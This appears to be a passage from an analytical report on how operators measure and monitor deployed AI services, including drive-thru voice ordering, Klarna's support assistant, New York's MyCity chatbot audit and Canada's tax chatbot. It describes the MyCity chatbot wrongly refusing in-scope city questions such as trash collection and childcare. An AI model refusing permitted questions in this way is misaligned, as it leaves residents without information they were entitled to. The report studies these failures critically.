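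Some forums keep outcomes confidential by rule. From 2023, air passengers who complained to Canada's transport regulator could not disclose the result unless both sides agreed. An Ontario judge struck down the rule in July 2026, over the opposition of Air Canada and other airlines, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court rules confidentiality clause for air travel complaints violates Charter* (2026). If Moffatt's dispute had gone through that process, other companies might never have heard of it. Operators can also ask a court to seal evidence, as OpenAI did with the chat records in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Privacy is a real reason to protect such records, but sealing them also prevents outsiders from checking what the chatbot said.

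The tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt* bound only Moffatt and Air Canada, not other courts. In a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Even so, in October 2026 three lawyers at a South African firm used it to discuss whether companies there could be liable for a chatbot's misleading statements (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*).

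An operator can know about a ruling and still not check its own system. A New York commissioner cited the Air Canada case a month after the decision but still vouched for the MyCity chatbot.

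## Operators' own measurements: drive-thru ordering and customer support

An operator that measures its own AI service can detect failures without waiting for a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. Fast-food chains are well placed to do this because a voice-ordering system can record what each customer said, what order was entered and how long the exchange took. Outsiders see only the figures that companies release, and each company defines them differently.

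### Accuracy, interventions and time

Order accuracy is the share of orders in which the ticket matches what the customer asked for. The intervention rate is the share of orders that a worker has to take over. Time per order shows whether the system is faster than a person.

Accuracy takes the most effort to measure, since somebody has to compare recordings with tickets, usually for a sample of orders. It also matters whether the operator counts items or whole orders. Suppose that a system gets each item right 97% of the time, and that a customer orders a burger, fries, a coffee, a cola and an ice cream. If mistakes are independent of each other:

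Chance that the whole order is right = 0.97^5 ≈ 86%

About one such order in seven would contain a mistake. To get 95% of them right, the system would need an item accuracy of about 99%. Mistakes tend to cluster, because a loud engine can spoil several items in the same order, so the gap between item accuracy and order accuracy is usually smaller than the formula suggests, though it can still be large enough to mislead. Popeyes UK reported 97% accuracy for a drive-thru pilot in 2024, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. That would be an excellent result if it counted whole orders, but only a mediocre one if it counted items.

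Intervention rates are easier to collect, since the system can log each takeover, but they are also easier to misread. The rate falls when the system improves, but it also falls when workers stop stepping in, even if orders are still wrong. When McDonald's began testing voice ordering, it had trouble training workers not to jump in and help, NBC Chicago reported.

A customer who gives up may not appear in either figure. *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurant operations, called a local pizzeria to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese, and its AI phone assistant kept insisting that he wanted two. He couldn't easily reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where employees told him the system had a bug. If the restaurant counted only completed phone orders, his call would not have affected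 its measured accuracy.

Time per order has a similar weakness. An order taken quickly at the speaker can still be wrong, and a worker then has to spend time correcting it at the window.

### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's bought Apprente, which made voice-ordering software, in 2019. By June 2021 it was testing the technology at ten Chicago restaurants. It sold the unit to IBM later that year and continued the test with IBM as the supplier.

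The first accuracy figure came from the company's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski. According to NBC Chicago, he told an investor conference that June that order accuracy was about 85% and that workers needed to take only about a fifth of orders. If the 85% refers to the orders the system took, the system completed about 68% of all orders correctly without a worker (0.80 × 0.85). If it refers to all orders, the figure is about 65%, assuming workers made no mistakes. Either way, about a third of orders needed a worker or came out wrong.

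A year later the test covered 24 restaurants in Illinois. Peter Saleh, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, surveyed franchisees (the independent owners who run most of the restaurants), and BTIG put accuracy in the low 80% range. McDonald's wanted 95% or more before a wider rollout, according to Restaurant Dive's account of the BTIG report. *McDonald’s Expands Drive-Thru Voice Assistant Pilot After IBM’s McD Tech Acquisition* (2022) gave the franchisees' figure as around 80%. BTIG still expected the technology could be ready for wider use later that year.

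In 2023 Saleh wrote that accuracy was still in the "low-to-mid 80 percent range", that operating costs were high and that franchisees saw little value in the test (Dodds, 2024, *McOver! McDonald’s ends its AI program for drive-throughs*). Reaching 95% is a bigger improvement than it looks, because going from 82% to 95% on a five-item order means cutting the error rate per item from about 4% to about 1%.

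An average accuracy in the 80s can also hide much worse service for some customers. ABC News reported that unnamed sources had told CNBC the system had difficulty with different accents and dialects. If nine in ten customers got the right order 90% of the time and the rest only 30%, the average would be 84%. An operator would have to break down its figures by restaurant or type of speaker to see the difference.

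Customers were meanwhile posting videos of their orders. One showed nine sweet teas that the customer hadn't asked for. She abandoned her order, according to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders — for now*. Another showed butter and ketchup added to an order of water and ice cream. Fortune (2023) was already covering these videos on 14 February 2023.

On 13 June 2024 McDonald's told franchisees that it would end its test of IBM's voice-ordering system, which had grown to more than 100 restaurants, and shut the system off by 26 July. Mason Smoot, chief restaurant officer for McDonald's USA, wrote that there had "been successes to date" but that the company wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly" (Morris, 2024, *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*). McDonald's declined to comment on the system's accuracy. IBM called its technology "fast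 and accurate in some of the most demanding conditions".

### Did the figures or the videos end the test?

The timing suggests that McDonald's ended the test because of the accuracy figures rather than the TikTok videos. Kempczinski knew about the 85% accuracy some 20 months before Fortune's story about the videos, and BTIG reported the shortfall eight months before it. McDonald's continued the test for 16 months after the story, whereas NEDA and DPD disabled their chatbots within about a day of an embarrassing post. The published accuracy figures also hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, which would have given a company waiting for 95% good reason to stop regardless of the videos.

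The comparison over time is rough because the test had spread to more restaurants and the later figures came from franchisees instead of the chief executive. It is also unclear whether McDonald's applied the 95% goal when it made its decision. In its statement, McDonald's said the aim was to simplify crews' work and give customers a faster, better experience. Morris noted that it was unclear whether the test had made service faster.

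Cost probably mattered too. If a worker has to keep listening in case the system fails, a restaurant may pay for the system and save little labour. McDonald's had also signed a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud in December 2023, and its next voice system used Google's technology, so it may have ended the IBM test partly because it expected better results elsewhere.

McDonald's most likely withdrew the system because of poor accuracy and high costs, though the videos may have made a weak result harder to defend. This is an inference from dates and second-hand figures, and no internal document has confirmed it. The evidence does show that McDonald's didn't need the videos to discover the problem. It detected the problem quickly, then took about three years to withdraw the system, spending much of that time finding out whether it would improve.

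### The 18,000 cups of water at Taco Bell

Accounts conflict on Taco Bell's best-known drive-thru failure, a customer's order for 18,000 cups of water. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* says the customer "seemingly crashed the system". Ha (2025), in *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI*, wrote that somebody had placed the order to "bypass" the AI and reach a person. The AI Incident Database describes it as a viral prank that "reportedly disrupted" the drive-thru.

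These accounts could all describe the same few seconds. If the system hands an impossible order to a worker, as it should, a viewer hears the bot stop and a person take over, which can look like a crash. The restaurant's log would show which account is right. A simple limit on quantities would catch such an order but might miss nine unwanted sweet teas, which could pass as a large family's request. Another clip that the BBC described, in which the AI repeatedly asked an increasingly angry man to add drinks, is better evidence of trouble for ordinary customers.

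In August 2025 Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that the company was having an "active conversation" about when to use AI. His own experiences with it had been mixed. Some coverage presented this as a pause with a single cause, as in Jalopnik's *18,000 Waters In One Order Causes Taco Bell To Pause AI Drive-Through*. In July 2026 Restaurant Dive reported that Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, had slowed and rethought deployment after both customer complaints and trolling.

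Taco Bell slowed its expansion of voice AI but did not roll the technology back. It had voice AI at more than 500 restaurants in August 2025. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reported that the number had grown to more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by July 2026. It was still above 890 in October.

The two totals may not describe the same system, however. According to Restaurant Dive, Yum had put a system it developed with Nvidia into about 500 restaurants starting in March 2025, while the 890 restaurants used one from Omilia, a partner since 2023. The growth shows that Taco Bell remained committed to voice ordering, but not that the system in the videos improved or is still in use.

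Yum has since pointed to a different measurement, staff retention. Its chief legal officer, Erika Burkhardt, said in October 2026 that AI was increasing retention by making jobs easier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*). Omilia reported early signs of lower turnover, with sales on par or better, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). These results are useful if they hold up, particularly given that the hotel robots made extra work for staff. But restaurants that received the system early may already have differed from the others, and none of these results measures how often orders were wrong.

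### Presto's off-site order-takers

The case of Presto Automation, a Californian supplier of drive-thru software, shows how much can depend on how an intervention is defined. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, took action against the company in January 2025. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) records the SEC's findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied.

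Presto told investors that its product, Presto Voice, eliminated human order-taking and had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. In the version based on its own technology, which Presto introduced in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to an off-site worker in a country such as the Philippines or India. Workers entered every order, and the software read back a confirmation. In a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

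The published rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a worker abroad entered an order and nobody in the restaurant stepped in, Presto counted it as an order without intervention. The rate might help a restaurant owner see how often the crew has to step in, but it doesn't show whether the software can take an order on its own.

Presto's executives knew that its advertised accuracy depended on human workers. In January 2022 one of them wrote that, with humans in the loop, "accuracy is not a major concern". A year later another objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors although the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto began to correct its statements in October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. That December it disclosed that its own non-intervention rate averaged 85% and reached 95% at only some restaurants.

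This was a disclosure failure that drive-thru customers may never have noticed. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law and, after considering the company's finances, imposed no fine. It did not order anyone to withdraw the system, and the case concerned harm to investors, not to customers who received the wrong food.

The findings also weaken a 2022 comparison by BTIG, which contrasted McDonald's accuracy in the low 80s with the 95% that Presto claimed. Presto was then using technology supplied by Hi Auto, and Presto's executives understood that human agents supported it to some extent. BTIG may therefore have been comparing McDonald's system with a mixture of software and people.

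### Drive-thru figures in late 2026

McDonald's returned to voice ordering in June 2026 with Archy, part of a Google-powered restaurant system called ArchIQ. It began at five restaurants in the Chicago area, according to FOX 9's *McDonald’s testing AI-powered drive-thrus*. In September the company announced it would start a US rollout in 2027. McDonald's says Archy is more than 90% accurate and will free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) notes that nobody has audited either figure.

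A second 90% figure, from a franchisee's post on X in June, measures something different. PYMNTS reported it as the share of more than a million orders that Archy had completed without an employee's intervention. Verdict Foodservice quoted the post's wording as "without human escalations". The Presto case makes this difference important, because only "human" clearly includes people off site. At 1,000 orders a day each, five restaurants would take 200 days to reach a million orders, so the total probably includes earlier tests or other locations.

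ArchIQ will also weigh bags before they leave the window. A scale could catch missing fries, but it wouldn't catch an order that Archy misheard, because the bag would match the incorrect ticket.

At Checkers and Rally's, a US burger chain, the number of orders that need a crew member's help has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The chain's AI ordering system takes 1.1 million orders a month. How much work this saves crews depends on the share of orders that needed help in January. The chain's chief information officer told Fortune (2024) that AI automated as much as 95% of orders. If 5% still needed help this January, the improvement would spare crews about 27,500 interventions a month. If 20% did, it would spare them 110,000, but one order in ten would still need a person.

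Bojangles, a chicken chain that uses Hi Auto's technology at nearly 500 restaurants, reports a "success rate" of 98% on more than a million orders a week. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) does not define success. At that rate, about 20,000 orders a week would not succeed.

| System and date | Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
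|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, 2021 | About 85% | Accurate orders | Chief executive |
| McDonald's and IBM, 2022 | Low 80s | Accurate orders | Franchisees, through BTIG |
| Presto, January 2023 | Above 95% | Orders without help from restaurant staff | Presto |
| Archy, June 2026 | About 90% | Orders without human help | A franchisee |
| Archy, September 2026 | Above 90% | Accuracy | McDonald's |
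| Bojangles, October 2026 | 98% | "Success" | Bojangles |
| Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, 2026 | 40% | AI orders without help from employees | Mystery shoppers |

Only the last row is an outside measurement. Mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, observed AI drive-thrus at the three chains for QSR Magazine's annual report. AI completed 40% of orders alone, double the previous year's share. The gap between this figure and the companies' 90% or more may partly reflect different chains, harder orders or a stricter definition of help, but it is large enough to matter. Taco Bell's inclusion in the list suggests that a chain can expand a system that still often needs workers' help.

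### Klarna's return to human agents

In customer support, operators track how many conversations a chatbot handles, how long they take and how customers rate them. In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries.

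In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. In an unusually direct admission, he said that cost had been a "too predominant" factor in how the company had evaluated its customer service, and that the result was lower quality. But the figures from 2024 had shown no loss of quality, so it isn't clear which measurement, if any, changed his mind. He may have relied on complaints or his own judgement.

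Averages can look good even when service is poor, because chatbots and people tend to handle different problems. Suppose human agents took five minutes to answer a simple question and 23 to answer a hard one, and two-thirds of questions were simple. Their average would be 11 minutes. A chatbot that answered only the simple questions, in two minutes each, would appear to save nine minutes per conversation but would really save three. Customers with hard questions might be no better off, or worse off if they had to get past the chatbot first.

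Klarna returned some work to people but kept the assistant, so this was at most a partial rollback. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing as much work as 853 agents, more than before it changed course. Klarna may have hired people more to guarantee access to a person than to reduce its use of AI.

### What operators publish

Only the operator, and sometimes its supplier, can compare thousands of recordings with the orders customers received. A customer sees one order, and a mystery shopper sees a few. The operator can also notice that accuracy has stopped improving, which a single video can't show.

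Companies seldom publish these data in full, and they choose when to publish anything. McDonald's published an accuracy figure in 2021, when its test was new, but declined to give one when it ended the test. It had legitimate reasons for caution, since publishing the figure could embarrass a supplier it still worked with or help a competitor. A company that publishes nothing also avoids awkward comparisons with rivals that release only flattering numbers.

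The less favourable figures came from people whose interests differed from the company's. Franchisees pay for the equipment and the labour, so they had reason to tell an analyst that the IBM system wasn't worth its price. The SEC could demand Presto's internal messages on behalf of investors. A privately held operator that owns all its restaurants might face neither pressure.

An operator can also describe a failure as the end of a trial. This was a fair description of the IBM project, which McDonald's had always called a test and ran in fewer than 1% of its nearly 14,000 US restaurants. But the company never announced what result would count as success. The public learned of the 95% goal through BTIG, and without it outsiders could not have told a failed test from a completed one. McDonald's would find it harder to call Archy a trial after the national rollout, which it is backing with $8.5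 billion in support for franchisees through 2036.

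## Why an operator's monitoring can miss errors: the New York audit

New York's MyCity chatbot is a rare case in which an operator's internal monitoring can be examined. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, collected user ratings, reviewed answers every week and calculated an accuracy rate. In 2025, auditors working for the City Comptroller, the elected official who examines how agencies spend public money, obtained some of these records. The agency thought the records showed that the chatbot worked well, but the auditors reviewed much of the same data and concluded that it didn't.

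The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity came out on 30 December 2025, 21 months after journalists published their test of the chatbot and five weeks before the city took it down. The audit covered the whole MyCity portal, which had cost more than $100 million, and the chatbot was a small part of it. In March 2025 the agency had extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general, using material from 311, the city's information line.

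### Fifty negative ratings and two percentages

Users could press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after an answer. In July and August 2025 they asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 people used the buttons, and 50 of them gave a negative rating. Two very different percentages follow:

Share of raters = 50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71%

Share of questions = 50 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 2.3%

The auditors and the agency's own weekly reports used the first calculation. But in its formal reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the agency switched to the second and said that negative feedback "hovers around 2.25 percent of all responses". The auditors objected that this method counts everyone who didn't press a button as satisfied.

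They were right, but 71% isn't the share of dissatisfied users either, because nobody knows what the users behind the other 2,130 or so questions thought. Judging from the ratings alone, the share of answers that disappointed somebody could be anywhere from 2.3%, if all of those users were satisfied, to 99% (2,180 out of 2,200), if none were.

Narrowing the range takes an assumption about who bothers to press a button. There were 2.5 negative ratings for every positive one. If a dissatisfied user is *k* times as likely to leave a rating as a satisfied one, then:

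Dissatisfied users per satisfied user = 2.5 ÷ *k*

| How much likelier dissatisfied users are to rate | Share of users who are dissatisfied |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 71% |
| 5 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 20% |
| 25 times | 9% |
| About 108 times | 2.3% |

The last row matches the agency's figure, which is correct only if every dissatisfied user pressed the button. That is hard to believe when about 97% of questions got no rating. The true share was probably well above 2%, and probably below 71%, since people with a complaint usually have more reason to leave a rating.

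User ratings also measure satisfaction rather than accuracy. A shop owner might give a thumbs-down to a correct answer that an expensive permit is required and a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that no permit is needed.

### What the agency counted as accurate

The agency also claimed that the chatbot "consistently provides over 95 percent accuracy in its generated responses". The auditors again disputed the denominator, because the agency had divided by a count of "User Prompts Recorded" instead of the larger number of questions asked. When the auditors divided by questions asked, the rates for August 2025 were between 84.8% and 92.7%. At roughly 1,100 questions a month, that would mean about 80 to 170 failures, compared with at most 55 on the agency's figure.

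The audit doesn't explain which questions went unrecorded. The agency's label for its count included the abbreviation "Q&R", which probably stands for questions and responses, so the count may have excluded questions that never got a proper response. If so, refusing difficult questions could have raised the chatbot's score.

The agency's rate also left out answers that its reviewers had marked as having "Room for Improvement". The auditors didn't report how many there were or exactly how the agency handled them, but an invented example shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000 questions and the operator records answers to 920 of them. Reviewers judge 880 answers right, 30 in need of improvement and 10 wrong. The operator could report any of these figures:

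- 880 of 1,000 questions asked, or 88%
- 880 of 920 recorded answers, or 96%
- 880 of the 890 answers that reviewers called simply right or wrong, or 99%

The auditors changed the denominator but kept the agency's own grading, so their recalculation doesn't show how many of the real answers were correct. If the agency's reviewers had approved a false statement about housing law, both the agency and the auditors would have counted it as accurate.

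In one weekly report, the agency's own staff analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including questions about the current mayor and how to apply for childcare. The audit doesn't describe how the agency chose the 48 questions, so the failure rate across all questions may have been different. The agency's claim of 95% accuracy could still be technically correct if a refusal didn't count as a "generated response".

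When users asked about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, the chatbot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", even though all three are city government topics. These failures differ from the ones journalists had found in 2024, when the chatbot confidently stated false rules. Users can easily recognise a refusal and give it a thumbs-down, but a landlord who is wrongly told that accepting vouchers is optional has no reason to rate the answer badly. The ratings therefore probably reflected refusals much better than false answers, which were more dangerous.

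### Asking the same question twice

The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. They asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line, and the chatbot said it had no information. They asked again, in the same words, and got a detailed answer.

Small changes in wording had a similar effect. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful reply, but the same question with "5 year old kid" got one. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors said this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

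A reviewer who reads transcripts one at a time could easily miss inconsistent responses. If one user gets a refusal and another gets a good answer, the inconsistency is visible only when someone compares the two conversations. The auditors doubted the agency's August report partly because it recorded no inconsistent responses. According to the audit, however, the July and August reports both listed inconsistent or inaccurate responses among the problems to fix. The agency therefore seems to have known about the inconsistency in general terms without counting it, at least in August.

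The audit doesn't give the number of questions the auditors asked or the share that produced inconsistent replies. The auditors also acknowledge that their test results were "not projectable", meaning that they can't be used to estimate how often something happened. The tests prove that the chatbot gave inconsistent replies, but not that it usually did. The agency therefore had reason to complain that the auditors relied on isolated examples, though this complaint doesn't apply to the ratings or the accuracy rate, which came from the agency's own data.

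### The agency's replies

The agency answered that generative AI can respond differently to the same question. That is true, but it is little help to a restaurant owner who asks once, gets a refusal and doesn't know that a second attempt would have worked. The agency also said it had fixed some problems and added a warning that the chatbot was in beta testing. Two years after launch, it had no plans to end the beta testing.

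The auditors recommended red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail. The agency said it already did this and reviewed responses every week. It supplied a one-page summary from 2023 as evidence of the testing, but the summary was too brief to show whether the testers had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

The agency disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations and "chose not to implement any changes", according to the New York City Comptroller's summary. However, only the recommendation on red-teaming concerned the chatbot's answers. The others dealt with planning, project staff, suppliers, childcare applications, page speed and whether the MyCity project should continue. The agency rejected the last of these but said it would welcome a review of MyCity under the incoming mayor.

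The auditors and the agency also disagreed about which page-speed standard applied. In the agency's tests, the chat feature on the landing page took more than 24 seconds to load. The auditors applied the city's standard for simple pages, an average of under three seconds, while the agency classed it as a complex transaction with a limit of 30 seconds. Anyone who gives up before the chat window opens asks no question and leaves no rating, so neither the 71% nor the 2.3% includes that person.

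The agency had resisted outside rules before. On 28 October 2024, seven months after the press test, Alex Foard, its executive director of research and collaboration, testified before the city council's technology committee. New York City Council's *NYC Council Technology Committee Hearing Reveals OTI’s Resistance to New AI Oversight Measures* (2024), a press release from the committee's chair, reports that Foard said the agency had completed 31 of the 37 actions in its AI plan. He opposed formal rules on how the city uses AI, saying they would quickly go out of date. The chair, Jennifer Gutiérrez, replied that "expertise without implementation" was an academic exercise. The release gives no error rate for the chatbot.

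Foard had a point that rules prescribing a particular technology or test become outdated. A requirement to publish how many questions a chatbot received, how many it refused and how many it got wrong would stay useful much longer. It would also have let outsiders do the auditors' recalculation a year earlier.

The mayor's office later attributed the chatbot's withdrawal to news stories. The audit may have contributed, since it appeared just as a new administration was taking over, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

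### Missing measures and impossible ones

*Evaluation Blindness* offers a formal way to describe what monitoring can miss. Let *M*₁, *M*₂, … *M*ₙ be all the measures that an operator has in place, such as error alerts, ratings and accuracy scores. Each has a range of readings that are normal when the system is working. Bajaj defines a detectability value, δ:

δ = 1 if at least one measure gives a reading outside its normal range

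δ = 0 if every measure reads as normal

When the system is failing and δ is 0, the operator's monitoring cannot detect the failure. Adding more measures of the same kind doesn't help if they also stay normal. An operator could track response times, outages and the number of conversations, and none of these would change if the chatbot began to misstate the minimum wage.

Bajaj distinguishes two causes. One is incidental blindness, in which the operator has the information to detect the failure but hasn't set up a check for it. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's website, so comparing its answers with that page could have exposed the error. Similarly, the agency could have detected MyCity's inconsistency by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing the replies.

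Structural blindness occurs when no measure based on the available information could reveal the failure. If a city webpage gives an outdated rule and a chatbot repeats it, no comparison between the answer and the city's documents will reveal the mistake. Only someone who knows the current law, or a resident who suffers the consequences, can discover it.

The boundary between the two is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a programming error in a software library for training language models. The usual training measures looked normal, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Because the specification was public, anyone who thought of this check could have made it. "Impossible" here means impossible with the information the operator has chosen to monitor.

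MyCity's ratings don't fit either category well. The agency had the ratings, and 50 negative ones out of 70 is hard to call normal. It then defended the chatbot by dividing the 50 by a much larger number. Bajaj's test depends on someone deciding in advance what counts as normal. The audit mentions no such threshold for MyCity's ratings, and without one an operator can always decide afterwards that the ratings were fine.

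### Nineteen silent failures out of 36

Bajaj also collected 36 publicly documented failures and classified 19 of them, or 53%, as silent, since no alert had fired.

| Type of failure | Public cases | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software or documents | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Servers and infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

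The infrastructure row is the easiest to explain, since a crashed server sets off alarms and a wrong answer usually doesn't. The evaluation row is less informative than it seems because it covers cases where the monitoring itself had failed, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without those cases, 14 of 31 failures (45%) were silent.

The sample of 36 cases is too small for a precise estimate. Even if it were a random selection of all failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. It was not random, because Bajaj drew the cases from court papers, regulators' documents, company reports, research papers and the press. This selection favours serious failures. It also leaves out undiscovered failures, which would all be silent, and many that an alert caught before anyone was hurt. These two omissions bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which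 has the larger effect. The cases also go well beyond chatbots and include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

The labels depend heavily on one person's judgement. Bajaj labelled every case, and a second engineer independently sorted 20 of them by type and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. But the second engineer received only the definitions of the types, so this agreement doesn't confirm which failures were silent. The paper's abstract describes 50 real incidents, but 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed, and the 53% figure excludes them.

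At least two of the silent safety and compliance failures came to light within three days. The median time to detection for all 13 such failures was 72 hours, so at least seven were detected within that time, and only five of the 13 were not silent. This is consistent with the chatbot cases, in which customers exposed the failures online within hours while the operators' alerts did not go off.

Bajaj also proposes a limit on failures, which depends on what a system does. For customer-facing services, the limit is five per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting for more. The auditors' recalculated rates for MyCity imply 73 to 152 failures per 1,000 questions, or 15 to 30 times the limit if each counts as one. Even at 99% accuracy, the best figure the agency claimed, MyCity would have twice as many failures as the limit allows. The limit is only one researcher's proposal, though, and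 a worked example in the paper overstates a credit system's failures tenfold. A city might reasonably accept more refusals than the limit allows from a free service, but hardly as many false statements about the law.

### How many transcripts to read

Reading a random sample of conversations is the most direct way to find errors that don't trigger an alert. If a share *p* of answers are wrong and a reviewer reads *n* of them:

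Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At Bajaj's limit of five failures per 1,000, *p* is 0.5%.

| Answers reviewed | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 300 | 78% |
| 600 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 answers is weak evidence that errors are rare. If one answer in 200 is wrong, 61% of such samples will contain no errors, and a clean sample can't rule out even an error rate close to 3%. To be fairly confident that errors are rarer than one in 200, a reviewer needs to read about 600 answers without finding one. MyCity received that many questions in about 17 days, so a large city could easily have reviewed enough answers.

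These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who catches half of them must read about 1,200 answers for the same 95% chance, and one who catches a tenth must read about 6,000. A reviewer who believes the chatbot's incorrect version of a rule will never find the error. Accuracy reviews therefore need people who know the law, or at least have time to look it up, which makes these reviews much more expensive than checking for rudeness or nonsense.

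Random samples also tend to miss errors on subjects that seldom come up. If one question in 1,000 concerns housing vouchers and the chatbot always gets it wrong, a sample of 600 questions has only a 45% chance of including a voucher question. A tester with a prepared list of important questions can ask about vouchers.

The Government of Canada (2025) published results from a larger review of AI Answers, a service it has been testing that draws on government webpages. The three trials included 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30% of them, or about 2,350. Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third, which still leaves about one answer in 30 wrong. If the evaluated questions were selected at random, the overall accuracy figure should be correct to within about one percentage point. These are still the operator's own numbers, but the government did report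 how many answers were checked.

### Canada's tax chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency, another part of the same government, did much worse in an outside test of Charlie, a chatbot it introduced in February 2020 to answer general tax questions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each about personal taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly.

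Six questions are too few to measure accuracy, since a score of two out of six is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 78%. The test does show that Charlie could get basic tax questions wrong, and that better answers were available elsewhere for free. Charlie was a rule-based chatbot, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so the result is weak evidence of how a generative chatbot would have performed on the agency's website.

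Most of the audit concerned the agency's telephone staff, and it is more informative about monitoring than the test of Charlie. The agency employed evaluators who listened to recorded calls and graded the answers. The auditors re-examined 51 of these evaluations:

| Calls about | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
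| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The evaluators were nearly right about accuracy but often overlooked missing information. The samples were small, and the percentages for benefits and business taxes are consistent with only ten calls each. In one case, an evaluator marked a call as accurate after assessing only one answer, although the others were wrong. The agency had increased its reviews from almost 20,000 calls in one year to more than 132,000 in the next, but reviewing more calls doesn't help much if evaluators skip answers.

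The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, based on surveys covering less than 2% of answered calls. As in New York, the figure left out the people the service had failed most, in this case callers who never reached an employee.

The auditors phoned the Canada Revenue Agency with general questions about personal taxes and found only 17% of the answers accurate. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the agency replied that it had measured 92% accuracy in its own monitoring, that the 17% came from just 50 calls, and that general questions made up about a fifth of all calls.

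Both could be roughly right. When the auditors listened to recordings of real calls about personal taxes, 93% of answers about a caller's own account were accurate, but only 50% of answers to general questions were. If four-fifths of calls are about the caller's own account, the average is about 84% (0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 50). The agency could report a respectable average while half of the people with general questions got a wrong answer. The chatbot, Charlie, handled only general questions, so the 50% figure is the fairer comparison for it.

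The audit didn't lead to a rollback. Two days after the audit's release, the Canada Revenue Agency told a parliamentary committee that a newer, generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 webpages instead of 6,000. That version had been about 90% accurate before its release, but the agency couldn't confirm its accuracy in live use, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Charlie, the older chatbot, was still on several of the agency's webpages that December.

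### Auditors as a detection channel

Business owners, journalists and the agency's own reviewers noticed that MyCity's chatbot gave bad answers before the auditors did. But the auditors could ask for internal reports. A customer or reporter who saw only the agency's 2.25% figure for negative feedback could not have known that its weekly reports calculated negative feedback differently.

That access depends on the operator's cooperation. The New York auditors requested planning documents for more than six months without getting adequate ones, and the ratings they published covered only two months of the chatbot's operation. The agency complained that the auditors lacked the technical expertise to judge the project. Auditors are also slow. The New York audit was published four months after the August ratings, and Charlie had been answering questions for more than five years before Canada's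 auditors published its score. Most private companies never face this kind of public audit.

Neither audit office could order an agency to change or withdraw its chatbot, but auditors can return to check whether anything has improved. New York State's Comptroller audited the city's management of AI in 2023 and later published a follow-up. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out the three recommendations from 2023 and had not finished its procedures for monitoring the accuracy and bias of the city's AI.

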